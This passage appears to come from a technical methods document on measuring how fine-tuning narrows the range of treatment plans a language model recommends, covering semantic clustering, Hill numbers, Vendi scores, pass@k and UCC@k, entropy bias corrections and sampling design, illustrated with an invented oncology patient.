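Other methods compare the texts without a predefined list of fields. The best known comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which uses it to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. The procedure compares each answer with one member of every existing cluster, placing the question before both answers for context. A small classifier labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The answer joins a cluster if both directions are entailment, and starts a new one if it matches no existing cluster. Against 300 hand-labelled answers, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

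Those were short answers to factual questions. Two letters recommending pembrolizumab will rarely entail each other, because one mentions a scan or a side effect that the other leaves out. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) makes this objection to strict entailment for long texts. Differences in length are a problem even for single sentences. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave entailment classifiers pairs of correct answers that stated the same fact at very different lengths, and the mean similarity was only 0.29. Comparing extracted plans instead of whole letters should remove many of these false splits. False merges remain possible, because a classifier trained on everyday language may treat FOLFOX and FOLFIRI as equivalent although they contain different drugs, and a final letter may not show whether the model asked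 for the test result or guessed it.

Pairwise judgements can also contradict each other. Suppose a classifier matches "FOLFOX" with both "FOLFOX plus bevacizumab" and "FOLFIRI", but doesn't match those two with each other. If each output is compared only with the first member of each cluster, the number of plans depends on the order of the outputs. All three form one cluster if "FOLFOX" comes first, but "FOLFIRI" starts a second cluster if "FOLFOX plus bevacizumab" comes first. *Intent Factored Generation* avoids this problem by comparing every pair and merging all outputs connected by a chain of matches, but a single false match can then merge two large clusters. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which takes all the matches into account, so an isolated error has less effect.

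*Embedding* methods turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and treat texts as alike if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions. The analyst sets a threshold and groups texts whose similarity exceeds it. This takes little compute, but it suits treatment plans badly, because two letters with different plans may differ only in the name of a drug. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the contradictory pairs still had a mean similarity of 0.91.

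Rewording causes the opposite error, making one plan look like two. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased mathematics solutions without changing the method. Even small changes in wording or notation left solutions with the same method further apart than original solutions with different methods. When same-method and different-method distances overlap like this, no threshold separates them.

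The choice of threshold matters even for answers of a few words. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human's on questions that had drawn several distinct answers. Embedding clusters agreed with the human on 82% of pairs at a distance limit of 0.05, but on only 66% at 0.15. Two-way entailment agreed on 84 to 85%.

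Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. Substituting it for the usual comparison step improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 test settings. But their training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, which is wrong for treatment planning. Plans A and B are both acceptable, and an encoder trained this way on clinical cases would learn to treat them as the same plan.

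A language model acting as *judge* can apply a written definition of sameness. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave a judge each mathematics problem with a set of correct solutions and had it group them by approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Human annotators agreed with each other on 64 of 80 test pairs (80%), and the judge matched the final human labels on 85% of the 80. It got two of the 64 agreed pairs wrong and ten of the 16 disputed pairs, so it is reliable on clear cases but does not help settle unclear ones. The study's conclusions held when a second model repeated the judging, so they are unlikely to result from a quirk of one judge.

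A capable general model may not be a good judge. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a small classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs reached 78% accuracy, while the prompted commercial models GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse. The models tested were old and the test had only 100 pairs, so the ranking may not hold for current models. A judge's errors also depend on its instructions. If told to ignore "minor differences", it may count regimens with and without bevacizumab as the same plan. Without that instruction, it may count two plans as different because of the timing of a follow-up visit.

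### How much detail a plan includes

Even with perfect extraction, we must still choose which decisions count when comparing plans. In the original table, merging D and E as "chemotherapy without asking" reduces the reference policy's five plans to four. Merging C with them, because all three give chemotherapy, leaves three. To compare regimens consistently, suppose two of the four rollouts in C chose FOLFOX plus bevacizumab and two chose FOLFIRI. The table shows the number of rollouts on each plan, from largest to smallest, at four levels of detail.

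| What the label records | Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug class | 20, 20 | 38, 2 | 36, 4 |
| Drug class and whether the model asked | 20, 16, 4 | 38, 2 | 36, 4 |
| Regimen | 14, 12, 8, 6 | 35, 3, 1, 1 | 35, 3, 1, 1 |
| Regimen and whether the model asked | 14, 10, 6, 6, 2, 2 | 35, 3, 1, 1 | 35, 3, 1, 1 |

Counting only regimens gives four plans before training and four after. Including the question gives six before and four after. Whether the number of plans falls therefore depends on the level used, but the leading plan's share rises at every level, so there is evidence of concentration here whichever level is chosen.

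Treating the dose as part of the plan can hide concentration. Doctors give pembrolizumab as 200 mg every three weeks or 400 mg every six weeks. If P's 35 rollouts of plan A were split 18 to 17 between these schedules, its most common plan would account for 18 rollouts instead of 35, even though its choice of drug would be just as concentrated.

The level of detail used to code plans can change which model looks more consistent. In *The imitation game*, Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025) gave each of five sarcoma cases to four models 21 times per model and coded the recommendations in two ways. The detailed coding kept the sequence of treatments, while the grouped coding combined treatment before and after surgery and ignored hyperthermia, a regional heat treatment. For one tumour near the shoulder blade, DeepSeek-R1's most common plan accounted for 28.6% of its answers under the detailed coding,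 compared with 42.9% for OpenAI-o1. Under the grouped coding, DeepSeek-R1's share rose to 52.4%, while OpenAI-o1's stayed at 42.9%.

In Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a surgical oncologist separated major components, such as whether to give chemotherapy at all, from minor ones, such as its duration. Of 90 outputs, 14 departed from the German guideline on a major component and another 9 only on a minor one. Reporting the two levels separately shows how serious the differences are. Two outputs gave no definite recommendation, and the study counted them as major deviations. In a count of plans they belong in the unreadable category, though the study's choice is reasonable for measuring whether a doctor gets usable advice.

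Analysts should fix the level before they see any results, because choosing it afterward would let them report either a loss of plans or no loss from the same rollouts. They should also report results for at least one coarser or finer level. For safety work, the main level should be fine enough that no group mixes guideline-concordant and guideline-discordant rollouts. Grouping by regimen alone is too coarse for the invented patient, because a rollout that guessed pembrolizumab without checking mismatch repair would join plan A. Recording the question also separates C from D and E.

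Published consistency figures are hard to compare for the same reason. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, cites one breast cancer study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries, and a head and neck cancer study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The studies covered different models and cancers, but a looser definition of "consistent" could also produce such a gap. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* queried models four times about each of 107 cases and reported how often each model agreed with the doctors' decision in each round. Gemini 3 Pro agreed in 74.8% of cases in both the second and third rounds. It may still have changed its answers for individual patients, because the total stays the same if as many answers move into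 agreement with the doctors as move out of it.

Average embedding similarity is even less informative about plans. In Lee's exercise study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal averages, 0.955 and 0.950, but all 120 of GPT-4.1's texts were different, while Gemini repeated texts and produced only 33 distinct ones. Lee also classified exercise intensity as low, moderate or high, which is much closer to comparing what a patient would do.

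### Checking the labels

To validate a grouping, two people who know the field should independently label the same sample of rollouts, without seeing which policy produced them or the program's labels. The sample should include extra rollouts from rare plans, since a random draw from a concentrated policy would contain hardly any. Overall error rates then need to be reweighted to the plans' true frequencies. Flathers and colleagues used 100 responses to refine the coding instructions and kept another 200 for a single final test, so that the instructions couldn't be tuned to the test.

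Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all rollouts follow one plan. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 pairs "same plan" and agree on 90 pairs in total. Raters who labelled at random with those frequencies would agree on 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. *Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction and allows for more than two raters and for missing labels. On whether a response advised against an intervention, Flathers and colleagues' human coders reached an alpha of 0.84 with each other, and the judge reached 0.83 with them. The judge also found 98% of the interventions, though this may be optimistic, because the coders saw its findings highlighted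 and had to notice for themselves what it had missed.

The validation has to cover the step that produces the plan counts. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, used one model both to group free-text medical answers by meaning and to mark them right or wrong. A clinician agreed with 89% of the right-or-wrong marks, but the groupings had only a manual review. The clinician's agreement is good evidence for the marking, but a model can mark answers well and still group them badly.

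Analysts comparing a policy before and after training should report the rates of false splits and false merges separately for each version. Suppose the reference policy and the tuned policy use the same two plans, but the reference policy writes more varied letters. If the grouping wrongly gives four of the reference policy's forty letters a separate label each, and makes no mistakes on the tuned policy's letters, the count falls from six plans to two even though the plans haven't changed. With 200 labelled rollouts from each policy and error rates near 10%, the uncertainty in the difference between the two policies' error rates is about six percentage points either way, so a smaller sample could easily miss a serious imbalance.

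Even if the error rate per pair is the same for both policies, the comparison may be distorted if the method merges all outputs connected by a chain of matches. Suppose 1% of pairs from different plans match by mistake, independently of one another. A policy that splits forty rollouts 20 to 20 between two plans has 400 pairs from different plans, so the chance that at least one false match merges the plans is 98%. With a 38 to 2 split, there are 76 of these pairs and the chance is 53%. The more varied policy is therefore more likely to appear to have a single plan, which would hide some of the narrowing.

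Rewriting some of the reference policy's letters in the tuned policy's style, while keeping every decision, directly tests for style effects. The labels should stay the same, and any that change are false splits. Changing only the drug in other letters should change every label, and any that stay the same are false merges. Neither test needs a human to label a large new sample.

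## Measures of spread for one input, and how many rollouts they need

After labelling, the data for one input are a list of counts. For the invented patient, the reference policy has 14, 10, 6, 6 and 4 rollouts on its five plans, while P and Q both have 35, 3, 1, 1 and 0. Let $n_i$ be the number of rollouts on plan $i$, $n$ the total and $p_i = n_i/n$ the plan's share. The standard measures of spread all summarise these shares in one number, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to rare plans.

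### From counting plans to the Hill numbers

The *number of distinct plans* is 5 for the reference policy and 4 for both P and Q. It counts a plan with one rollout the same as a plan with 35, so it hardly reflects the narrowing. It also tends to grow as the analyst draws more rollouts.

The *share of the top plan* rises from 0.35 to 0.875. This measure is easy to interpret as the chance that a doctor who asks once gets the most common plan. However, it ignores how the remaining rollouts divide. It is the same whether the other five rollouts all give one alternative plan or five different ones.

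*Shannon entropy*, used above for tokens, applies equally to the shares of plans:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The terms for the reference policy are 0.367, 0.347, 0.285, 0.285 and 0.230, which add up to 1.51 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The total for P and Q is 0.50 nats.

Entropy is hard to read as an amount of diversity. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but its entropy in base 2 is 4, compared with 3 for the first. Jost therefore converts entropy to the number of equally common species that would produce it. The entropy of $D$ equally common plans is $\ln D$, so a policy with entropy $H$ has an *effective number of plans* $D = e^H$. This is 4.54 for the reference policy and 1.64 for P and Q.

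The *inverse Simpson index* is the inverse of the chance that two rollouts, picked at random with replacement, follow the same plan. This chance is $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0.24 for the reference policy and 0.77 for the tuned ones. The index is again an effective number of plans, 4.17 and 1.29 respectively.

These measures belong to one family. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that the number of species, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index all yield effective numbers, which differ only in how far they include or ignore rare species. The *Hill number* of order $q$ is

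$$^qD = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q=1$ the formula is undefined, but its limit is $e^H$. As $q$ grows without bound, it approaches one divided by the top share.

| Order | Measure | Reference | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of distinct plans | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 4.54 | 1.64 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 4.17 | 1.29 |
| ∞ | Inverse of the top share | 2.86 | 1.14 |

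*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes a Hill number as the inverse of an average share. Here, the average is taken over rollouts, using the share of each rollout's plan. For the reference policy, the arithmetic mean is 0.24, which gives a Hill number of 1/0.24 = 4.17. The geometric mean is 0.22, which gives 4.54. A policy is diverse in this sense if its rollouts typically belong to plans with small shares.

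Jost prefers order 1 because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, whereas lower orders overweight rare species and higher orders overweight common ones. For plans, order 1 is a sensible main measure, with order 2 or the top share reported alongside it. If the effective number falls at order 1 but not at order 2, the policy has mostly lost rare plans. A fall at order 2 means that the common plans have changed too.

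All Hill numbers have a *doubling property*, meaning that they double when a finer labelling rule splits every plan into two equally likely plans, for instance by a dosing schedule that the policy picks at random. The reference policy would go from 4.54 to 9.08 and P from 1.64 to 3.28, so their ratio would stay at 2.8. The ratio of their entropies would fall from 3.1 to 1.9, although the narrowing had not changed. Comparisons between policies should therefore use ratios of effective numbers or, equivalently, differences in entropy.

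As their matching counts imply, no measure in the table separates P from Q.

The average effective number over many patients depends on whether we average the effective numbers themselves or the entropies. If a policy has an effective number of 1 for one patient and 9 for another, the plain average is 5, but averaging the two entropies and then taking the exponential gives 3. Jost recommends averaging the entropies first and finds no theoretical justification for averaging the effective numbers directly.

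The same arithmetic separates variety within patients from variety between them. For two patients with equal numbers of rollouts, dividing the effective number for the pooled rollouts by the average effective number per patient, calculated through entropies as above, gives a ratio between 1 and 2. The ratio is 2 if the policy always recommends one treatment to the first patient and another to the second, and 1 if it picks at random between the same two treatments for both.

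### Measures that work on tokens and text

Many studies measure spread without labelling plans. The most common measure is *token entropy*, the entropy of the next-token probabilities averaged over the steps of a rollout.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that adding up these step entropies along each rollout, and then averaging over rollouts, gives the entropy of the complete text, including its length. A deterministic labelling rule assigns every text exactly one plan, so that total splits into two parts:

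$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{plan}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{plan}).$$

The second part is the variety of texts that express the same plan, and it is usually far larger. A rollout of 300 tokens at 0.3 nats per token has 90 nats of entropy. The narrowing from the reference policy to P is 1.02 nats, about 1% of that, so an increase of 0.0034 nats per token in the variety of wording would hide it in the total.

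"Average token entropy" can mean an average that weights every token equally or one that weights every rollout equally. Suppose half the rollouts are 10 tokens long with 1.0 nats per token and half are 90 tokens long with 0.1 nats per token. The first average is 0.19 nats per token, and the second is 0.55. Cheng and colleagues define a measure of each kind. If training changes rollout lengths, one average can rise while the other falls.

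They also found that per-token entropy correlated nearly three times as strongly with diversity of meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models, after controlling for length, task and prompt. The same per-token entropy therefore corresponds to different amounts of diversity of meaning before and after tuning, so per-token entropy is a poor substitute for counting plans when comparing the two.

*Distinct-n* is the fraction of word sequences of length $n$ that are unique in a pool of texts. A ten-word letter contains eight three-word sequences, so two identical letters have a distinct-3 of 8/16, or 0.50. Changing only the drug's name in the middle of one letter creates three new sequences and raises the score to 11/16, or 0.69. Keeping the drug but completely rewriting the rest of that letter raises the score to 1. The score therefore rises more for the rewrite than for the change of treatment,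 and in a 300-word letter the change of drug would barely affect it.

Longer texts also repeat more sequences, so distinct-n tends to fall with length. Rath and colleagues checked for this by cutting every solution to the same 157 words and recalculating distinct-n. This removes the effect of length but not of style.

*Mean pairwise similarity* compares every pair of outputs and averages the scores. The score can be the cosine similarity of embeddings or a direct comparison of words or characters. *QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) used four direct comparisons, including Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. If two letters each contain 60 distinct words and differ only in the word that names the drug, their Jaccard similarity is 59/61, or 0.97.

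The *Vendi score* turns such similarities into an effective number. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it from the $n \times n$ table $K$ of similarities between outputs, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as shares of a whole. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and $n$ if they are all completely dissimilar. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation required grows with the cube of $n$ in the general case. This is manageable for forty rollouts.

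*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to every Hill order and shows that it reduces to the ordinary Hill numbers when different types have zero similarity. Setting the similarity to 1 for rollouts with the same plan and 0 for all others therefore gives 4.54 and 1.64 again. An analyst could also use intermediate values, so that two chemotherapy regimens count as more similar to each other than to immunotherapy. This option is attractive if clinicians choose the values.

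The Vendi score can be badly misleading when the similarities come from a general-purpose embedding. Suppose a policy splits its letters evenly between two drugs, the text is otherwise identical, and letters with different drugs have a similarity of 0.91. The eigenvalues are 0.955 and 0.045, and the Vendi score is only 1.2. A policy that writes forty paraphrases of a single plan, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two, scores 3.3, so it appears almost three times as diverse as the policy with two plans.

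In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the measured diversity of 73 website designs depended on how the designs were represented. The order-2 Vendi score was 12.0 for images of the full pages and 16.3 for the shallowest crop. Sorting the same sites into six types, and counting each site that fit none of them separately, gave an order-2 effective number of 6.0. Each figure is a valid measure of something different, but only a count based on the decisions themselves measures plans.

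### Why pass@k cannot count correct plans

Studies of reinforcement learning often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct, as a sign of whether training preserved diversity. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw $n \ge k$ outputs, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

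The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ outputs that contain no correct one. If "correct" means guideline-concordant for the invented patient, policy Q has 4 correct rollouts out of 40 and a pass@8 of 0.61. Plugging the observed rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^8$ gives 0.57. This shortcut is too low on average because the curve bends downward, so underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

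*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the estimator. The outputs must be independent draws for the same prompt, and $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$. Five plans listed in one reply aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A larger $n$ is useful because the estimate can only be 0 or 1 when $k$ equals $n$.

If a single output is correct with probability $p$, the true value is

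$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

As Rath and colleagues point out, this formula uses nothing else about the policy. P has 35 rollouts on pembrolizumab and 3 on the two-drug combination. A policy with 19 on each would also have 38 correct rollouts, and so the same pass@k at every $k$, even though it uses the two acceptable plans equally.

Pass@k falls when a policy can no longer answer some questions correctly. Suppose two policies are each right half the time on average. The first always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while the second has an even chance on every question. Their average pass@8 values are 0.50 and 0.996, respectively. A fall in pass@k at large $k$ therefore shows that some questions have become nearly unsolvable for the policy, but a stable pass@k doesn't show that the policy has kept several ways of solving a question.

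Lee, Lyou and colleagues propose the *unique correct count*, UCC@k, to fill this gap. It groups the correct outputs into $m$ clusters and adds up the chance of drawing each one at least once. That sum equals $m$ minus the chances of missing each cluster:

$$\text{UCC@}k = m - \binom{n}{k}^{-1}\sum_{j}\binom{n-c_j}{k},$$

where $c_j$ is the number of outputs in cluster $j$. The result is the expected number of different correct plans among $k$ outputs. At $k=1$ it equals pass@1, and at $k=n$ it is simply the number of correct clusters. The table compares the three policies with the even split of 19 and 19.

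| Measure | Reference | P | Even split | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| pass@8 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| UCC@2 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| UCC@8 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 1.99 | 0.70 |

UCC@8 separates P from the even split, which pass@8 cannot do. On UCC@$k$, P scores higher than the reference policy at $k=2$ because it is right more often, but lower at $k=8$ because it rarely produces its second concordant plan. Lee, Lyou and colleagues warn that at small $k$ the measure largely reflects correctness, and they rely on values of 32 or more. How large $k$ must be depends on how many plans there are and how rare they are. For a patient with two acceptable plans, eight rollouts are enough to show the difference.

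The clustering is a weaker part of their method. They group mathematics solutions by TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to uncommon ones. On AMC23, a set of school competition problems, their training method averaged about 101 "unique" correct solutions among 256 samples, compared with 27 for GRPO. Few such problems can have a hundred different solutions, so much of this count is probably variation in wording. The formula works equally well with plan labels, which are the better input for treatment plans.

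Applying the formula to every plan, right or wrong, gives the expected number of distinct plans among $k$ rollouts. With $k=8$, this number is 4.0 for the reference policy and 1.9 for both P and Q. Song and colleagues track a similar quantity, diff@k, which counts distinct final answers to a math question. The formula also helps when one policy has more rollouts than the other, because it lets us compare both at the same $k$.

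### What a small sample misses

The figures so far are calculated from a sample of forty rollouts, with no correction for sample size. Small samples make a policy look more concentrated than it is. For example, the entropy calculated from three rollouts is at most $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, even if the policy has a hundred equally likely plans.

Suppose the reference policy's true shares are those in the example, so its true entropy is 1.51 nats. Entropy calculated directly from the observed shares, known as the *plug-in estimate*, would average 0.78 nats with three rollouts, 1.22 with eight and 1.46 with forty. An analyst who drew forty rollouts before training and eight afterward would on average measure a drop in entropy even if training had changed nothing.

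For a policy with $K$ possible plans, the average shortfall is approximately $(K-1)/(2n)$. The *Miller–Madow correction* adds this amount back, using the number of plans observed, $\hat K$:

$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{\hat K - 1}{2n}.$$

With forty rollouts, the correction adds 0.05 for the reference policy and 0.04 for P. With eight rollouts, it raises the reference policy's average estimate from 1.22 to 1.40. That is still too low, because eight rollouts usually miss at least one plan, which makes $\hat K$ too small as well.

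Equal sample sizes don't remove the bias from a comparison. With eight rollouts each, the plug-in estimates for the reference policy and P would average 1.22 and 0.34 nats. The difference is 0.88 instead of the true 1.02, so small samples understate the loss of diversity here.

Other corrections use the number of *singletons*, $f_1$, which are plans that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next rollout follows a new plan is $f_1/n$. P has two singletons, so this chance is about 5%. The reference policy has none, so the estimate is zero. The *Chao–Shen estimator* scales each observed share by the coverage $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$ and gives extra weight to plans that a sample could easily have missed:

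$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C p_i \ln(\hat C p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C p_i)^n}.$$

| Effective number of plans | Reference | P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 4.54 | 1.64 |
| Miller–Madow | 4.78 | 1.70 |
| Chao–Shen | 4.56 | 1.90 |

All three estimates show that most of the variety has gone. They differ more for P than for the reference policy, because the Chao–Shen correction uses the two singletons as evidence of further plans. A singleton may be a labelling mistake, so someone should read those rollouts before applying the correction. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* addresses an equivalent problem in identifying microbes from DNA.

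McCabe and colleagues tested these corrections on language models with ten answers per question, using an estimate from a hundred answers as the target. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error for one model was 2.04 with the plug-in estimate and 1.31 with Chao–Shen. Their own hybrid estimator, which also uses a classifier to measure how similar the answers are in meaning, reduced it to 0.73. The hybrid had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. Its error on the biomedical questions was still substantial, so a correction can't fully replace more samples. Paninski (2003) warns more generally that in some sampling conditions, estimates of information remain biased even after correction, and standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

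The Simpson index has an advantage here. Its estimate of the chance that two rollouts match is unbiased at any sample size if it counts pairs of different rollouts:

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This gives a chance of 0.22 for the reference policy and 0.77 for P. It also makes order 2 a good choice for a study with many patients and few rollouts per patient, as long as the analyst averages the chances over patients before taking the inverse.

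The main safety concern is often whether the sample missed a particular plan. A plan with share $s$ is absent from $n$ independent rollouts with probability $(1-s)^n$.

| True share of the plan | Absent from 3 rollouts | Absent from 40 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 0.001% | 11 |
| 10% | 73% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 67% | 299 |

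Flathers and colleagues' audit used three rollouts per prompt, which is reasonable for estimating averages over many prompts. On any one prompt, though, three rollouts would usually miss a plan with a 5% share.

The same formula gives a bound for a plan that never appears. Setting $(1-s)^{40} = 0.05$ gives $s = 0.072$, so if a plan never appears in forty rollouts, the 95% upper bound on its share is about 7%. P never produced plan C, which recommends chemotherapy despite a known mismatch-repair deficiency, but it could still do so as often as one time in fourteen. To show with the same confidence that the plan's share is below 1%, we would need 299 rollouts in which it never appears.

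It isn't certain that C became rarer. The reference policy produced it 4 times and P never did, but if training had no effect on C, all four would still come from the reference policy by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence that the top share rose is much stronger. It rose by 0.525, with a standard error of about 0.09, so forty rollouts are ample for detecting a change of this size in one patient. With eight rollouts per policy, the standard error would be about 0.21.

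The top share has its own upward bias because the analyst picks the top plan from the same rollouts used to measure its share. If a policy uses five plans equally often, each has a true share of 20%, but in eight rollouts at least one plan must appear at least twice, so the observed top share is at least 25%. A study can avoid this by using one set of rollouts to identify the top plan and another to measure its share.

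### Comparing two policies

A fair comparison needs the same inputs, prompts and *top-p* for both policies, as well as the same temperature. Top-p restricts the sampler to the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches $p$. Suppose one token determines whether the model asks about mismatch repair, and training moves the probabilities of the two options from 60% and 40% to 75% and 25%. At a top-p of 0.7, the sampler keeps both options before training but only the more likely one afterward, so a modest shift looks like the complete loss of a branch.

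Rath and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 throughout, so they sampled from the model's full distribution. Lee, Lyou and colleagues trained with a top-p of 1 but evaluated at 0.7. A study of the policy should sample from the full distribution, and a study of a deployed product should also sample with the product's settings.

Repeating the comparison at several temperatures shows how much of the narrowing comes from sharpening the same distribution. If a single token determined P's plan, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the effective number of plans from 1.64 to 2.94. The reference policy's is 4.54, so temperature alone would not restore the lost variety. Real plans depend on many tokens, and much of the text may become incoherent at a temperature of 2, so the results should include the share of unusable rollouts at each temperature.

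Each policy should have the same number of rollouts per input. Forty rollouts is a reasonable default for estimating entropy and the top share when the policy has only a few plans. A search for rare dangerous plans needs several hundred, at least on the inputs where such plans would matter most.

The analyst should then calculate the difference between the policies for each patient and average the results. Patients vary greatly in how many plans are plausible, and comparing the policies on the same patient removes this variation. For entropy, the exponential of the average difference is the typical factor by which the effective number of plans changed.

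Uncertainty in that average depends mainly on the number of patients, because rollouts for the same patient resemble each other. A hundred patients with forty rollouts each give 4,000 rollouts, but if the correlation between rollouts for the same patient is 0.5, these carry about as much information on an overall rate as 195 independent ones. A *bootstrap clustered by input* accounts for this correlation. It draws a hundred patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's rollouts together, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Rath and colleagues did this with 100 mathematics problems and 3,000 repetitions for one of their comparisons.

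Resampling individual rollouts with replacement is a worse choice for measures of spread because it duplicates some rollouts and drops others, so rare plans can disappear. P's sample contains four plans, but bootstrap samples from it would contain 3.2 on average. *One Tool, One Taste?* rejected this bootstrap for the same reason and reported two other intervals for its effective number of 12.0. A jackknife, which recalculates the result with one site left out at a time, gave 9.1 to 15.0. Repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 sites without replacement gave 11.0 to 12.8. The jackknife interval is safer to use, because the second range is narrow partly because any two of its subsets share at least 59 sites.

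Repeated sampling from one trained model doesn't show what would happen if the developers ran the training again. That requires several *training seeds*, meaning separate runs with different random choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports that performance on high-risk cases collapsed in some seeds when GRPO rewarded only the final outcome. A single run could have missed this. A study also needs enough cases in each group it reports separately, and this paper's held-out diagnostic cases included only two high-risk ones.

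Rath and colleagues and Song and colleagues each used three seeds, which is enough to reveal a large inconsistency but gives only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. A standard 95% interval based on three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a large number of runs. A bootstrap over patients that keeps the same three runs estimates how those three models would perform on new patients, but not how a model from a fourth run would perform.

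Finally, a change in accuracy can change the spread by itself. A policy that stops making several different mistakes loses plans without losing any good ones. If $a$ is the share of concordant rollouts, entropy splits exactly into three parts:

$$H = H(a) + a\,H_{\text{con}} + (1-a)\,H_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $H(a)$ is the entropy of the split between concordant and discordant rollouts, and $H_{\text{con}}$ and $H_{\text{dis}}$ are the entropies of the plans within each group.

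| Contribution to entropy, in nats | Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant or discordant | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Which concordant plan | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Which discordant plan | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

P and Q have the same total for different reasons. Most of P's loss comes from making fewer and less varied mistakes. Q has lost most of the contribution from concordant plans because it seldom produces one. P's concordant plans have also become less varied, and their effective number falls from 1.84 to 1.32. Their contribution in the table changes less because a larger share of P's rollouts is now concordant.

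The effective number among Q's concordant rollouts is 1.75, close to the reference policy's 1.84, but it is computed from only four rollouts. Comparing equal numbers of correct rollouts avoids giving one policy a larger sample than the other. Rath and colleagues did the equivalent for wrong answers, drawing exactly four per problem wherever at least four existed. This method excludes inputs with too few qualifying rollouts. When the comparison uses correct plans, the excluded patients are those for whom a policy is nearly always wrong, so the study should report how many there were and what the policy recommended for them.

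## Drawing rollouts as a decision tree and measuring its branches

A decision tree can show how policies P and Q differ even though their entropy is the same. It starts from one point, splits wherever the policy's decisions differ between rollouts, and records how many rollouts follow each path. Comparing the tree before and after training shows which decisions became less varied and what the policy now does at each one.

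Summary figures can hide such changes. Chen and colleagues report that their policy earned more reward during training while making fewer queries. This may be an improvement, since their scoring penalises excessive investigation, but the number of queries doesn't show which questions the model dropped. There seems to be no standard method for comparing treatment plans branch by branch before and after tuning. The method below combines a way of merging rollouts, a theorem about entropy in trees, and techniques for resampling from language models.

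### Building the tree

In *PORTool* (2025), a method for training models that use software tools, each node of the tree represents a history that several rollouts share, including the tools' replies. The same structure works for treatment plans once an analyst has coded the text as decisions:

1. Code each rollout from both policies as an ordered list of decisions and replies, such as "asks about mismatch repair; reply: deficient; pembrolizumab".
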